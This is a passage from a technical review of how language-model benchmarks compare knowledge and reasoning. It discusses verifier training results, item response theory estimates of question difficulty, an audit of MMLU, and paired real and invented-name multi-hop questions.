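For each of three models, Wang and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the correct option from the model's internal states before it answered. The probe did better on two knowledge tests than on two reasoning tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA (the knowledge tests), and by 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA (the reasoning tests). The margin is largest on SciQ, which is also by far the easiest of the four for this model. With ordinary prompts, the model scores 95% on SciQ and between 39% and 54% on the others. Its contrast between knowledge and reasoning tests may therefore have as much to do with base accuracy as with knowledge.

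They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the knowledge tests' advantage came from their prompts. The two groups of tests had used different prompts, so they ran every test with both, and the knowledge tests kept their advantage. They also looked at another internal measure, the share of a model's internal values that are close to zero while it reads a question. Adding the same closing word to every prompt considerably changed how the 24 benchmarks ranked on this measure, so they drew no conclusion about knowledge and reasoning from it.

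### Questions written to share a format

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) avoided one of these problems by having experts write new questions. For each of eight scientific domains, such as molecular simulation and circuit analysis, a specialist wrote knowledge questions about the facts a task requires and reasoning questions about the inferences it requires. All the questions are multiple-choice, with four to six options. Two other experts reviewed each question for correctness, clarity and difficulty, and rejected any that someone could easily find online.

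This produced 417 knowledge questions and 175 reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 83% of the knowledge questions and 75% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 67% and 61% for GPT-4o and 75% and 67% for GPT-OSS-120B. Ríos-García and colleagues note that the reasoning questions are generally harder. Much of the difference comes from one domain, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, where no model got more than 31% of the reasoning questions right. Without that domain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 84% on both kinds of question, and the gap for the other two models shrinks to 4 or 5 percentage points. In machine learning and in planning chemical syntheses, all three models did better on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions.

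In inorganic qualitative analysis, which means identifying the ions in a sample by chemical tests, the knowledge and reasoning questions happen to be close to matched in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on both kinds, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 60% on both. But there are only 20 questions of each kind, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's true accuracies could still differ by almost 30 points. Some of the reasoning questions also depend on recall. In one, a black salt dissolves in acid to give a green solution, which then forms a red precipitate with a reagent called DMG. A chemist who knows that this result indicates nickel needs little further reasoning. Experts can also disagree about whether a question tests knowledge or reasoning, and one sample question, about the safest scanning mode for a microscope tip, has "reasoning" in its description and "knowledge" among its keywords.

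Multiple choice gives the knowledge and reasoning sets similar accuracy from guessing, but it may measure recognition more than recall. Wang and colleagues tested this on SciQ and MathQA with six models. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell in every case, typically by about 35 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option typically lowered accuracy by about 1 point. The models relied on seeing the right answer for both the science and the mathematics questions, so multiple-choice scores may be a poor measure of what they could answer without options.

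### Thinking step by step

Several of these studies also measured whether asking a model to think step by step helps more with reasoning than with recall. Their results differ, which shows how much the answer depends on conditions the comparisons don't control.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested four models that reason before answering, with and without the words "think step-by-step" in the prompt. Adding these words raised accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for all four, by 0.8 points on average. On MATH, accuracy fell slightly for three of them. The study's explanation is that training with rewards had already taught the models to reason well when solving math problems but not when recalling facts.

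The exception was GPT-5.2. The cue raised its accuracy from 90.4% to 91.6% on MATH and from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA, so it helped mathematics at least as much as trivia. GPT-5.2 was also the only model with nearly equal accuracy on the two tests without the cue. The other models had larger gaps. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 60% on TriviaQA, 31% on Natural Questions and 81% on MATH.

Thapa and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped more on questions labeled as knowledge than on those labeled as reasoning. Compared with choosing an option directly, reasoning first raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 8.5 points on knowledge questions and 4.7 points on reasoning questions. Taking the most common of 64 direct answers also helped more on knowledge questions, adding 2.2 points compared with 0.5 on reasoning questions. If the labels cleanly separated recall from reasoning,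 the larger gain from step-by-step reasoning on knowledge questions would be surprising, though not impossible, because such reasoning can help a model retrieve facts.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Step-by-step prompts raised the average reasoning score of 14 out of 16 models but the knowledge score of only 9, and the change in knowledge was not statistically significant. Their individual results suggest that answer format explains much of this:

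| Model | MathQA, ordinary prompt | MathQA, step by step | GSM8K, ordinary prompt | GSM8K, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 33% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32% | 79% | 89% | 89% |

MathQA and GSM8K both consist of mathematical word problems, and both are in the reasoning group. MathQA is multiple choice, and the models probably picked a letter immediately unless told to think first. GSM8K requires a free-form answer after eight examples, and the models probably wrote out their working whether or not they were told to think first. The benefit of telling models to think first on MathQA therefore depends on what they did under the ordinary prompt. All four benchmarks with free-form answers are in the reasoning group, so comparing group averages can't separate the effect of format from that of reasoning.

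### Rewarding correct answers

Two of the studies also trained models with an answer key as the verifier, which bears more directly on whether a verifier can add knowledge. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access* trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for an answer that matched the key exactly and 0.5 for one that only contained it, with a small penalty for ignoring the required format. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another language model first extracted the answer from each response, accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%. Much of the gain in exact matches therefore came from putting answers in the expected form.

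The training also helped with facts from other tests. By the more lenient measure, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts. The increase on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not significant. The gains were smaller on tests with lower base accuracy, as Yang and colleagues also found.

The trained model also improved on MATH when the prompt omitted the step-by-step cue, although it had trained only on trivia. On many of the trivia questions it newly got right, it stated the correct answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more deeply. Both observations suggest that part of the effect may be general, such as better judgment about when to commit to an answer. The study did not train a second model on mathematics in the same way, so it can't show whether rewards work better for one kind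 of task.

Thapa and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They took multiple-choice questions from three medical tests and kept only those that neither Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly more than half the time. From these they made three training sets of 7,627 questions each: one of questions labeled as reasoning, one of questions labeled as knowledge, and one of questions chosen at random. They then trained the same medical version of Llama on each set, rewarding correct answers.

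| Training set | Accuracy on knowledge questions | Accuracy on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| Hard reasoning questions | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Hard knowledge questions | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| Hard questions at random | 62.6% | 48.9% |

The gains were nearly the same for every training set. Training on the reasoning set produced the largest gains, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, about ±1 point for knowledge and ±1.5 points for reasoning. Training with rewards also raised knowledge scores by slightly more percentage points than reasoning scores, even when the training questions were labeled as reasoning.

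This is evidence against a large difference between the two kinds of training question, but the two sets were only partly matched for difficulty. With a shared pass-rate ceiling of 50%, one set could average 45% and the other 20%, and the earlier examples showed how much the spread of pass rates affects what a model can learn from rewards. The sets were also not cleanly separated. A question entered the knowledge set if the classifier gave it less than a 75% probability of needing reasoning, so the set could include questions that, by the classifier's estimate, were more likely than not to need reasoning. This overlap would make the effects of the two sets look more alike.

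### What these comparisons can support

The table gives the accuracy of one model from each comparison, along with differences in format and checking. For the 24 benchmarks, it gives the lowest and highest scores in each group.

| Comparison | Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Answer format | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and GSM8K | Qwen-2 7B | 29% | 76% | Short answers; worked solutions | The model's own verdict, with more methods for GSM8K |
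| TriviaQA and MATH | GPT-OSS-20B | 60% | 81% | Free answers in both | Answer key, after a language model extracts the trivia answer |
| Sorted biomedical questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48% | 36% | Multiple choice, number of options varies | Answer key |
| 24 labelled benchmarks | Gemma-3-12B | 47–94% | 13–92% | Free answers only in the reasoning group | Answer key |
| Expert-written science questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 75% | Four to six options in both | Answer key |

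None of the five comparisons matches its tasks on base accuracy, and only two, TriviaQA with MATH and the expert-written questions, come close to matching them on format. Checking against an answer key is equally reliable for facts and derivations, so differences in ease of checking can't explain most of these results. But only the first comparison tests a fallible verifier, and it used different methods for the two kinds of task.

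Studies like these are an easy way to find patterns worth investigating, such as the small benefit models get from grading their own trivia answers, or the improvement in recall of some facts when models are rewarded for others. They can't show that knowledge dependence causes a pattern, because difficulty, format or prompt wording could also produce it. Some of the data could support a stronger test without any new questions. Song and colleagues collected 128 graded answers per question on both Natural Questions and GSM8K, so they could select questions from each that the same model answers correctly equally often and measure the gap again. If it remained near zero for the facts and positive for the mathematics, unequal base accuracy could no longer explain the difference, although the missing derivations still could.

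## Estimating item difficulty from the answers of many models

Sampling one model many times shows how hard each question is for that model, but measuring how sharply a question separates weaker models from stronger ones requires answers from many models. Researchers usually analyse these answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, and call each question an item.

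### From a table of answers to a difficulty

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each language model and a column for each question, with 1 marking a right answer and 0 a wrong one. The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is its failure rate, the share of zeros in its column. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a measure of difficulty should also account for how capable the models are. A question that half of a group of strong models fail is harder than one that half of a group of weak models fail.

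The one-parameter logistic model (1PL) therefore gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

so the log-odds of success are simply θ − b. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance.

If every model has answered every question, the 1PL ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates, because its estimate of b for a question depends only on how many models answered it correctly. The spacing between questions changes, since an increase in the failure rate from 90% to 99% raises b far more than an increase from 50% to 59%. The order can change only when different models have answered different questions, or when the formula has more parameters.

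The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When a question's discrimination, *a*, is high, the chance of success rises steeply with ability. With this parameter, it matters which models succeeded. A question that strong models answer correctly and weak ones don't has high discrimination. If strong and weak models succeed about equally often on another question, its discrimination is close to zero, even if both questions have the same failure rate.

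The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor c, such as 0.25 for a question with four options:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The table shows the chance of a right answer on four questions that all have difficulty 0.

| Question | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, no guessing | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| a = 2, no guessing | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
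| a = 0.3, no guessing | 35% | 43% | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| a = 1, c = 0.25 | 34% | 45% | 63% | 80% | 91% |

The abilities and difficulties are not directly observable, so software searches for the values that make the observed table most probable. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) hold the questions' parameters fixed while improving the abilities, then hold the abilities fixed while improving the questions' parameters, and repeat until the values settle. Sun and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which also assumes beforehand that abilities and difficulties cluster around 0.

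The answers alone don't determine the scale for ability and difficulty. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of ability to 1. In the 1PL and 2PL, a difficulty of 0 then means that a model of average ability for that table has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A question with difficulty 0 in a table of stronger models is therefore harder than one with difficulty 0 in a table of weaker models.

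All three formulas also rest on assumptions that may fail for language models. They give each model a single ability across all questions in the table, so questions that draw on two abilities need a more elaborate formula. They assume that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is known. Two questions about the same engraver violate this assumption, because a model trained on his biography will probably get both right. The formulas also assume that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability, regardless of who trained them.

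### Equal for the population, unequal for the model

Suppose a researcher fits the 2PL separately to a table of factual questions and a table of algebra problems, using the same models for both, then picks one question from each table with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The average model answers each question correctly half the time, so the two look perfectly matched.

The model in the experiment, however, has a knowledge ability of −0.5 and a reasoning ability of +0.5. Its pass rate is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%, on the factual question and 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, on the algebra problem. Gains from any verifier would then start from 38% on the factual question and 62% on the algebra problem, and which task seemed to benefit more could depend on the scale used to measure those gains. To match the factual question for this model, the researcher would need an algebra problem of difficulty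 1, which the average model solves 27% of the time.

Fitting a single ability to both tables would hide the problem, because the model's strengths and weaknesses would average out to an ability near 0. The fit would then predict a 50% pass rate on both questions.

Difficulty estimates from a population therefore can't replace sampling the model under test. They can narrow a large pool to promising items, so that fewer need sampling, and they come with estimates of discrimination, which one model's pass rates can't provide. The harm from the mismatch depends on how far models' knowledge and reasoning abilities diverge.

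### An audit of MMLU

The largest relevant analysis is of MMLU, a test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to high school psychology. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the 2PL to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. To check the difficulty estimates, they split the models at random into two groups of 500 and fitted each separately. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

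This shows that 500 models of this kind are plenty for estimating difficulty, but not that the estimates hold for other kinds of model. The 1,000 entries contain only 50 combinations of model family and size, so each random half contains close relatives of the models in the other half. When Paquin and Jain compared difficulties estimated from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama-2, with those from 606 more recent ones, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2, the correlation fell to 0.832. The choice of formula also mattered, since difficulties from a one-parameter fit correlated at 0.894 with those from the 2PL.

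Next they tested whether MMLU measures one ability or two. The test's designers had classified 19 subjects, with 3,153 questions, as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and the other 38 as non-STEM. Paquin and Jain gave each model separate STEM and non-STEM abilities, and let each question depend on only one of them. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A separate check that didn't use item response theory gave a correlation of 0.977.

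Both values are reliably below 1, and the version with two abilities also predicted hidden answers better, but only very slightly. Across about 704,000 hidden answers, it raised the probability given to the actual answer by roughly 0.03% on average. The correlation is high partly because the models ranged from 3 million to more than 180 billion parameters. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities would correlate strongly across such a range.

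The gap between a model's STEM and non-STEM abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19. Suppose a STEM question and a non-STEM question both have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A model with a gap of 0.19, centred on that difficulty, would have pass rates of about 48% and 52% on them, so the mismatch in the earlier example would be minor for most models in the audit. But Qwen2-72B, which Paquin and Jain describe as tuned for reasoning, had a gap of 0.88 in favour of STEM, which corresponds to pass rates of about 61% on the STEM question and 39% on the other. Experiments on verifiers often use models with this kind of training. The gap between pure recall and pure reasoning is probably larger than the gap between STEM and non-STEM, because both halves of MMLU contain some recall and some reasoning.

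### What makes a question hard

Paquin and Jain also tested whether a question's wording predicts its difficulty. They computed nine measures from the text, including sentence complexity, word rarity, the number of negations and the length of the longest chain of logical steps. Together, the measures explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. On questions held out from the fit, the measures explained 7.3% in STEM and 3.6% elsewhere.

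Wording has little to do with difficulty on this test. A small language model's numerical representation of the whole question and its options explained only 12.7% of the variation in difficulty, less than the 13.5% explained by the question's subject alone (one of 57). The answer options alone explained 6.8%, about twice as much as the nine measures of the question's text. Questions were harder when the best wrong option closely resembled the right one. Matching factual and reasoning questions on length and readability therefore does almost nothing to match their difficulty.

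Only one of the nine measures clearly behaved differently in the two halves: entity density, the share of a question's words that belong to named entities. Denser STEM questions were harder, but density was unrelated to difficulty outside STEM. Paquin and Jain interpret this to mean that a named entity in a STEM question adds a condition the model has to work with, while elsewhere it gives the model a cue for recall. This would fit the distinction between reasoning and knowledge well. But spaCy, the software they used to find the entities, labels numbers and quantities as entities by default. Unless they removed those labels, dense STEM questions may just contain more figures to calculate with. The effect is also small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in STEM difficulty.

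### How the guessing floor imitated an effect of ability

One part of the audit shows that multiple choice can easily produce a false difference between models. Paquin and Jain measured how steeply each model's accuracy on STEM questions fell as the number of logical steps in the question increased. Accuracy fell much more steeply for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.772 between ability and slope, which made them appear more sensitive to reasoning depth.

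A weak model that already guesses on most questions has a slope that looks flat, because its accuracy can't fall much below 25% however deep the reasoning gets. To see how much of the pattern this could explain, Paquin and Jain simulated answers with a 25% guessing floor and no link between ability and sensitivity to depth. The same procedure gave a correlation of −0.899 on the simulated answers, stronger than the real one. Among the more able half of the models, the correlation was −0.397 in the real data and −0.119 in the simulation, so guessing explained less of it there.

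They then included the guessing floor in the response model and estimated the link directly. An increase of one standard deviation in depth lowered the log-odds of success by 0.300 for a model of average ability and by 0.386 for a model one unit more able. Ability still has an effect, but it is modest.

The same error could arise in an experiment on verifiers. If a model guesses on most of the factual questions but solves many of the reasoning questions, anything that harms its performance will seem to harm reasoning more, because its accuracy on the factual questions is already near chance and can't fall much further.

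### Whether MMLU mainly measures retrieval

Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU's total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. They first argue that the total follows non-STEM performance more closely than STEM performance because 78% of the questions are outside STEM. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 92% are also in the top 50 for non-STEM questions, but only 78% are in the top 50 for STEM. Someone who used the total to pick 50 candidates for scientific work would therefore miss 22% of the top 50 models for STEM.

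Paquin and Jain report that several of their supporting results weaken under stricter comparisons. Questions from one subject share sources and authors, so the audit has closer to 57 independent observations than 14,042.

| Result | Stricter comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The nine text measures, taken together, act differently in the two halves | Resampling that treats each subject as one unit | 0.060 |
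| The text measures predict difficulty better in STEM | Moving whole subjects between the halves at random | 0.08 |
| The total score misses 22% of the top STEM models | Random sets of questions as large as the STEM half, which miss 14.4% | 0.086 |
| The total score misses 22% of the top STEM models | Random groups of whole subjects, which miss 22.4% | 0.61 |

The last row is the most damaging because a random group of subjects disagrees with the total score about as much as the STEM subjects do. The 22% therefore doesn't show that STEM questions require anything special. The result for entity density remained significant under the strict resampling, with a p-value of 0.014 after correction for testing nine measures. The method also doesn't find differences everywhere. When Paquin and Jain applied it to HellaSwag, a common-sense test with questions from two sources, the text measures behaved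 the same way in both.

The rough split between subjects is a bigger problem for the conclusion than any p-value. College biology counts as STEM although it requires a lot of recall, and formal logic counts as non-STEM although it consists of inference. Nobody classified the individual questions as retrieval or reasoning, so the audit shows that most of MMLU lies outside STEM, not that most of it tests retrieval.

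Takayama and Shimizu provide better evidence for the claim. They fitted the 2PL separately to each MMLU subject, using 6,544 models from two public leaderboards. Average discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics, 0.24 in college mathematics and 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero. Questions that don't separate models contribute little to the differences between models' total scores, so those differences must come mostly from other subjects. The assumption of a single ability also fitted mathematics poorly. One underlying factor accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra.

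Most of these answers came from a leaderboard that recorded the probability a model gave each option right after the question, before it could write any working. Models tested this way will guess on many mathematics problems, and problems on which every model guesses can't separate strong models from weak ones. MMLU's mathematics questions might separate models well if the models could work through them. The evidence supports the claim that MMLU scores mostly reflect retrieval when models have to answer immediately, which is narrower than Paquin and Jain's claim.

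These figures confirm the Chapmans' worry about matching on a large scale. Suppose a government and politics question and a high school mathematics question both have difficulty 0, and each has the average discrimination for its subject. If a model's ability in each subject rises from 0 to 0.5, its chance of success rises from 50% to 84% on the politics question but only from 50% to 53% on the mathematics question. (Takayama and Shimizu's formula multiplies a by 1.702, a convention that makes their discriminations smaller than those in the formulas above.) An experimenter who had matched the two questions on difficulty alone would conclude that the treatment improved knowledge and barely changed reasoning.

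### Choosing the models

Few researchers have answers from thousands of models to the questions they want to use, particularly if the questions are new. Sun and colleagues used a small, deliberately varied group of models instead. They ranked models by overall score on a public leaderboard, divided the ranking into ten tiers, drew one model from each tier, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. These 12 models had between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. Each answered every question in 21 benchmarks between 4 and 32 times. For four further benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as repairing software, Sun and colleagues used published results from 15 to 66 stronger models.

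To test how stable the difficulties were, they refitted the 1PL with one model removed at a time. On each of the 21 benchmarks, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. This is a fairly weak test, since each new fit still used 11 of the 12 models. It shows that no single model dominated the result, but a different group of 12 might give noticeably different difficulties, as the contrast between early and recent models on MMLU suggests.

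Twelve models are also too few to estimate more than difficulty. The 1PL did better than the 2PL on 21 of the 25 benchmarks by a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity, and on the other four the 2PL estimates were numerically unreliable. Most fits with two or three abilities did not reach stable values. The 1PL was a reasonable choice for Sun and colleagues' purposes, but it gives all questions the same discrimination. A researcher who uses it for a matched comparison therefore rules out by assumption a difference that matching on difficulty can miss. The much larger MMLU data show that discrimination can vary tenfold between subjects.

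More samples from the same models don't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu distinguish the number of answers from the number of respondents. Asking a model the same question again reduces the noise in its own pass rate, but it doesn't show how another model would do. In their simulations, the error in the estimates of a question's difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. The models also have to be really different, because a hundred fine-tuned copies of one base model would mostly repeat the same information.

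Some systems provide the probability a model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. Recording these probabilities yields more information per model than recording only whether each answer was right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu developed a method that accepts either kind of record. In one simulation, they started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models. Adding probabilities from 50 models improved the difficulty estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. But when they started with probabilities from 100 models, adding right-or-wrong answers from others increased the error at first, because the method gave these noisier answers equal weight.

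The two kinds of record may also measure different things. If a model gives 40% to the right option and 20% to each of the other three, it is right every time when it outputs its most probable option, but its pass rate is 40% when it samples from these probabilities. Twenty-two models appeared on both of Takayama and Shimizu's leaderboards, and their estimated abilities were higher on the one that recorded only whether the most probable answer was right. Converting the probabilities on the other leaderboard into single choices removed much of the difference. Experiments that draw many samples per question need the pass rate, so the probability is more relevant to them.

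Even with a large sample, a question can be harder for one family of models than for another of the same overall ability. Paquin and Jain compared Llama models with other families. By a standard classification, between 30% and 45% of MMLU questions showed at least a moderate bias for or against the other family, depending on the family. The share was about 7 points higher in STEM. If the model under test comes from a family that is rare in the calibration sample, its pass rates may therefore differ from what its overall ability and the estimated difficulties predict, and more often on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks.

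### Choosing the questions

Once a researcher has difficulties and discriminations, they can guide the choice of questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this with an adaptive test. They fitted the 2PL to the answers of 102 models on each of six benchmarks. To evaluate a new model, their procedure repeatedly picks the question that should tell most about its ability, given its answers so far. The measure of informativeness is the Fisher information,

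I = a² · P · (1 − P),

where P is the model's expected chance of success. A question with discrimination 1 contributes 0.25 if the model has a 50% chance and about 0.05 if it has a 5% chance. Lowering the discrimination to 0.3 cuts the contribution at 50% to about 0.02.

With 100 questions per benchmark, the adaptive test predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 8.7 places, compared with 16.9 for accuracy on 100 random questions. Its scores also fluctuated much less from one stage of training to the next. Fitting the 2PL to random questions gave most of the improvement in prediction, but most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing questions adaptively.

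The procedure also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. When the key is wrong, strong models fail at least as often as weak ones, so the question has low discrimination and the procedure rarely selects it. In Paquin and Jain's data, questions that human reviewers had flagged as faulty had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. Flagged questions were more common outside STEM (7.0% against 4.7%). A researcher who collects very hard factual questions will therefore collect many wrong keys along with the obscure facts, and a verifier that uses those keys would reward wrong answers.

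Hofmann and colleagues' method skips questions that a model almost never answers correctly, but studies of missing knowledge have to keep them. Calibration is of little use for these questions anyway. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions that no calibration model answered correctly effectively receive the same maximum difficulty. A forgotten engraver's birthday and a competition problem that none of these models solved would look equally hard, even if a slightly better model could solve the problem and no model could ever produce the date.

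A benchmark may also contain no question of the required difficulty. Sun and colleagues placed the questions of each benchmark on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest and looked for gaps. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that researchers often use to monitor training with verifiers, the five largest gaps cover half the scale. A factual question whose difficulty falls in one of these gaps has no match in AIME24. Sun and colleagues filled such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions. They gave each new version to the same 12 models, kept the models' abilities fixed and estimated only the new difficulty. The best versions missed their targets by 0.005 on average. The true misses are probably larger, because Sun and colleagues used the same noisy estimates to choose these versions from many candidates. Only one of the eight benchmarks they tried, the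 biology questions of MMLU-Pro, depends heavily on facts.

Their theory also suggests a way to limit how much an imperfect match could affect the results. They measure the distance W between two distributions of difficulty as the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If the difference between two models' scores never changes faster than L per unit of difficulty, then replacing one distribution with the other can't change the average difference by more than L × W. Sun and colleagues use this to judge whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, but the same inequality applies when the two "models" are one model with and without a verifier. Suppose the verifier's gain never changes faster than 4 percentage points per 0.1 on the scale, and the factual and reasoning sets are 0.1 apart. The mismatch can then account for at most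 4 points of any difference in gains. If reasoning gained 12 points more than recall, something other than difficulty must explain at least 8 of them.

This calculation requires a common scale for both sets. Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark separately to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 on one benchmark doesn't correspond to 0.5 on another. The tested model's failure rate is a safer scale because it means the same thing for facts and for algebra.

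### Judging difficulty from the text

A language model that could estimate a question's difficulty by reading it would save the time and money needed to gather answers from many models. Most research on this concerns difficulty for human test takers. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to label 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They scored agreement with the real levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confusing easy with hard counted four times as much as missing by one level. The best language model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on questions with known levels, reached 0.625.

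All the language models had trouble identifying hard questions, and more capable models weren't better at it. With default settings, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1 and tended to underestimate difficulty, probably because a model that can answer nearly all the questions easily has little basis for predicting which ones people find hard.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found the same bias on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, whose official difficulties come from a 3PL fit to students' answers. It tested ten models and eight styles of prompt. The best models put the questions in a moderately accurate order but systematically rated them too easy. This error probably won't cancel out in a comparison of two sets, because its size is likely to vary with the type of question. The models did considerably worse on questions with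 diagrams or tables, which they saw only as written descriptions and which make up 62.5% of the mathematics questions but 12.7% of those in the human sciences. Factual and reasoning sets that a model rated equally difficult could therefore easily differ in real difficulty.

Such ratings are even less suitable for predicting which questions are hard for language models. Park and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, fitted a one-parameter model to the answers of 65 language models, and the resulting difficulties correlated at only 0.35 with those for people. Even a judge that predicted human difficulty perfectly could therefore predict model difficulty poorly, which is a concern for problem sets that rely on judges' ratings, such as IsoSci. Predicting model difficulty directly from the text works little better, at least on MMLU, where a language model could explain 12.7% of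 the variation. That reduces the typical error by only about 7% compared with assuming that all questions are equally hard. With fifty sampled answers from the model under test, a pass rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

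## Problem pairs built to share a structure

Other models' answers and judges' ratings only roughly predict how hard a question will be for the model under test. Some researchers therefore build pairs of questions that take the same steps to answer but depend on different knowledge. If a model does better on one question in a pair, the difference should come from its knowledge.

### Real names and invented names

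In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote every question twice, once about real people and places and once about invented ones. One question asks whom the actor Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named after. To answer it, a model needs to know that Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that Vancouver is named after George Vancouver. The invented version asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Researchers call these multi-hop questions because the answer depends on a chain of facts.

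The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". Gu and colleagues took a densely connected part of it and had a language model invent a new name for every named person, place, organisation and work. The names had to suit the type of thing and be consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They moved all dates forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. Words such as "university" stayed the same, so a model's general knowledge still applies.

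A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style page about each invented entity, and a second step put the real names and dates back in to make the matching real page. The invented pages came first because a model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data, which contains nothing about an invented country. The researchers then told a model that each invented page described something real under changed names, asked what it was, and deleted every page whose subject the model identified.

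A question's difficulty depends on the pattern of facts behind it. The six patterns combine two, three or four facts. Some are simple chains. In others, two chains meet, as in a question about which organisation employs one scientist's student and has another scientist's advisor as a member. A pattern that adds a step to another should be harder than the original. Each fact in a question comes from a different page, and the question never names the intermediate links, such as Vancouver. The two versions of each of the 1,200 questions use the same pattern and nearly the same wording.

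A researcher inspected 30 of the question pairs and found them all satisfactory. With a sample that small, up to about 10% of the pairs could still be faulty. One of the published real-name examples asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed.

### Equal steps, unequal accuracy

Gu and colleagues tested four models on the questions under four conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model sees only the question. In one search condition, it searches the pages once before answering, and in the other it alternates between searching and reasoning. In the last condition, it receives ten pages, including all the ones it needs. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those in the answer key. A partly correct answer therefore earns some credit. The first number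 in each cell is for real names and the second is for invented names.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 21.6 / 0.2 | 19.4 / 0.6 | 17.1 / 1.6 | 21.6 / 1.8 |
| One search | 49.8 / 24.4 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 43.5 / 22.1 |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 / 38.1 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 30.7 / 18.4 | 38.3 / 23.6 |
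| Pages supplied | 88.1 / 90.1 | 75.4 / 80.3 | 66.4 / 76.7 | 73.6 / 82.8 |

Although the two versions need the same steps, the models scored about 20 on one and about 0 on the other in the closed-book condition. Gu and colleagues use this gap to measure how much stored knowledge helps, but a shared structure therefore doesn't produce two sets of equal base accuracy. Selecting different questions couldn't fix this, because the models almost never answer the invented versions correctly without the pages.

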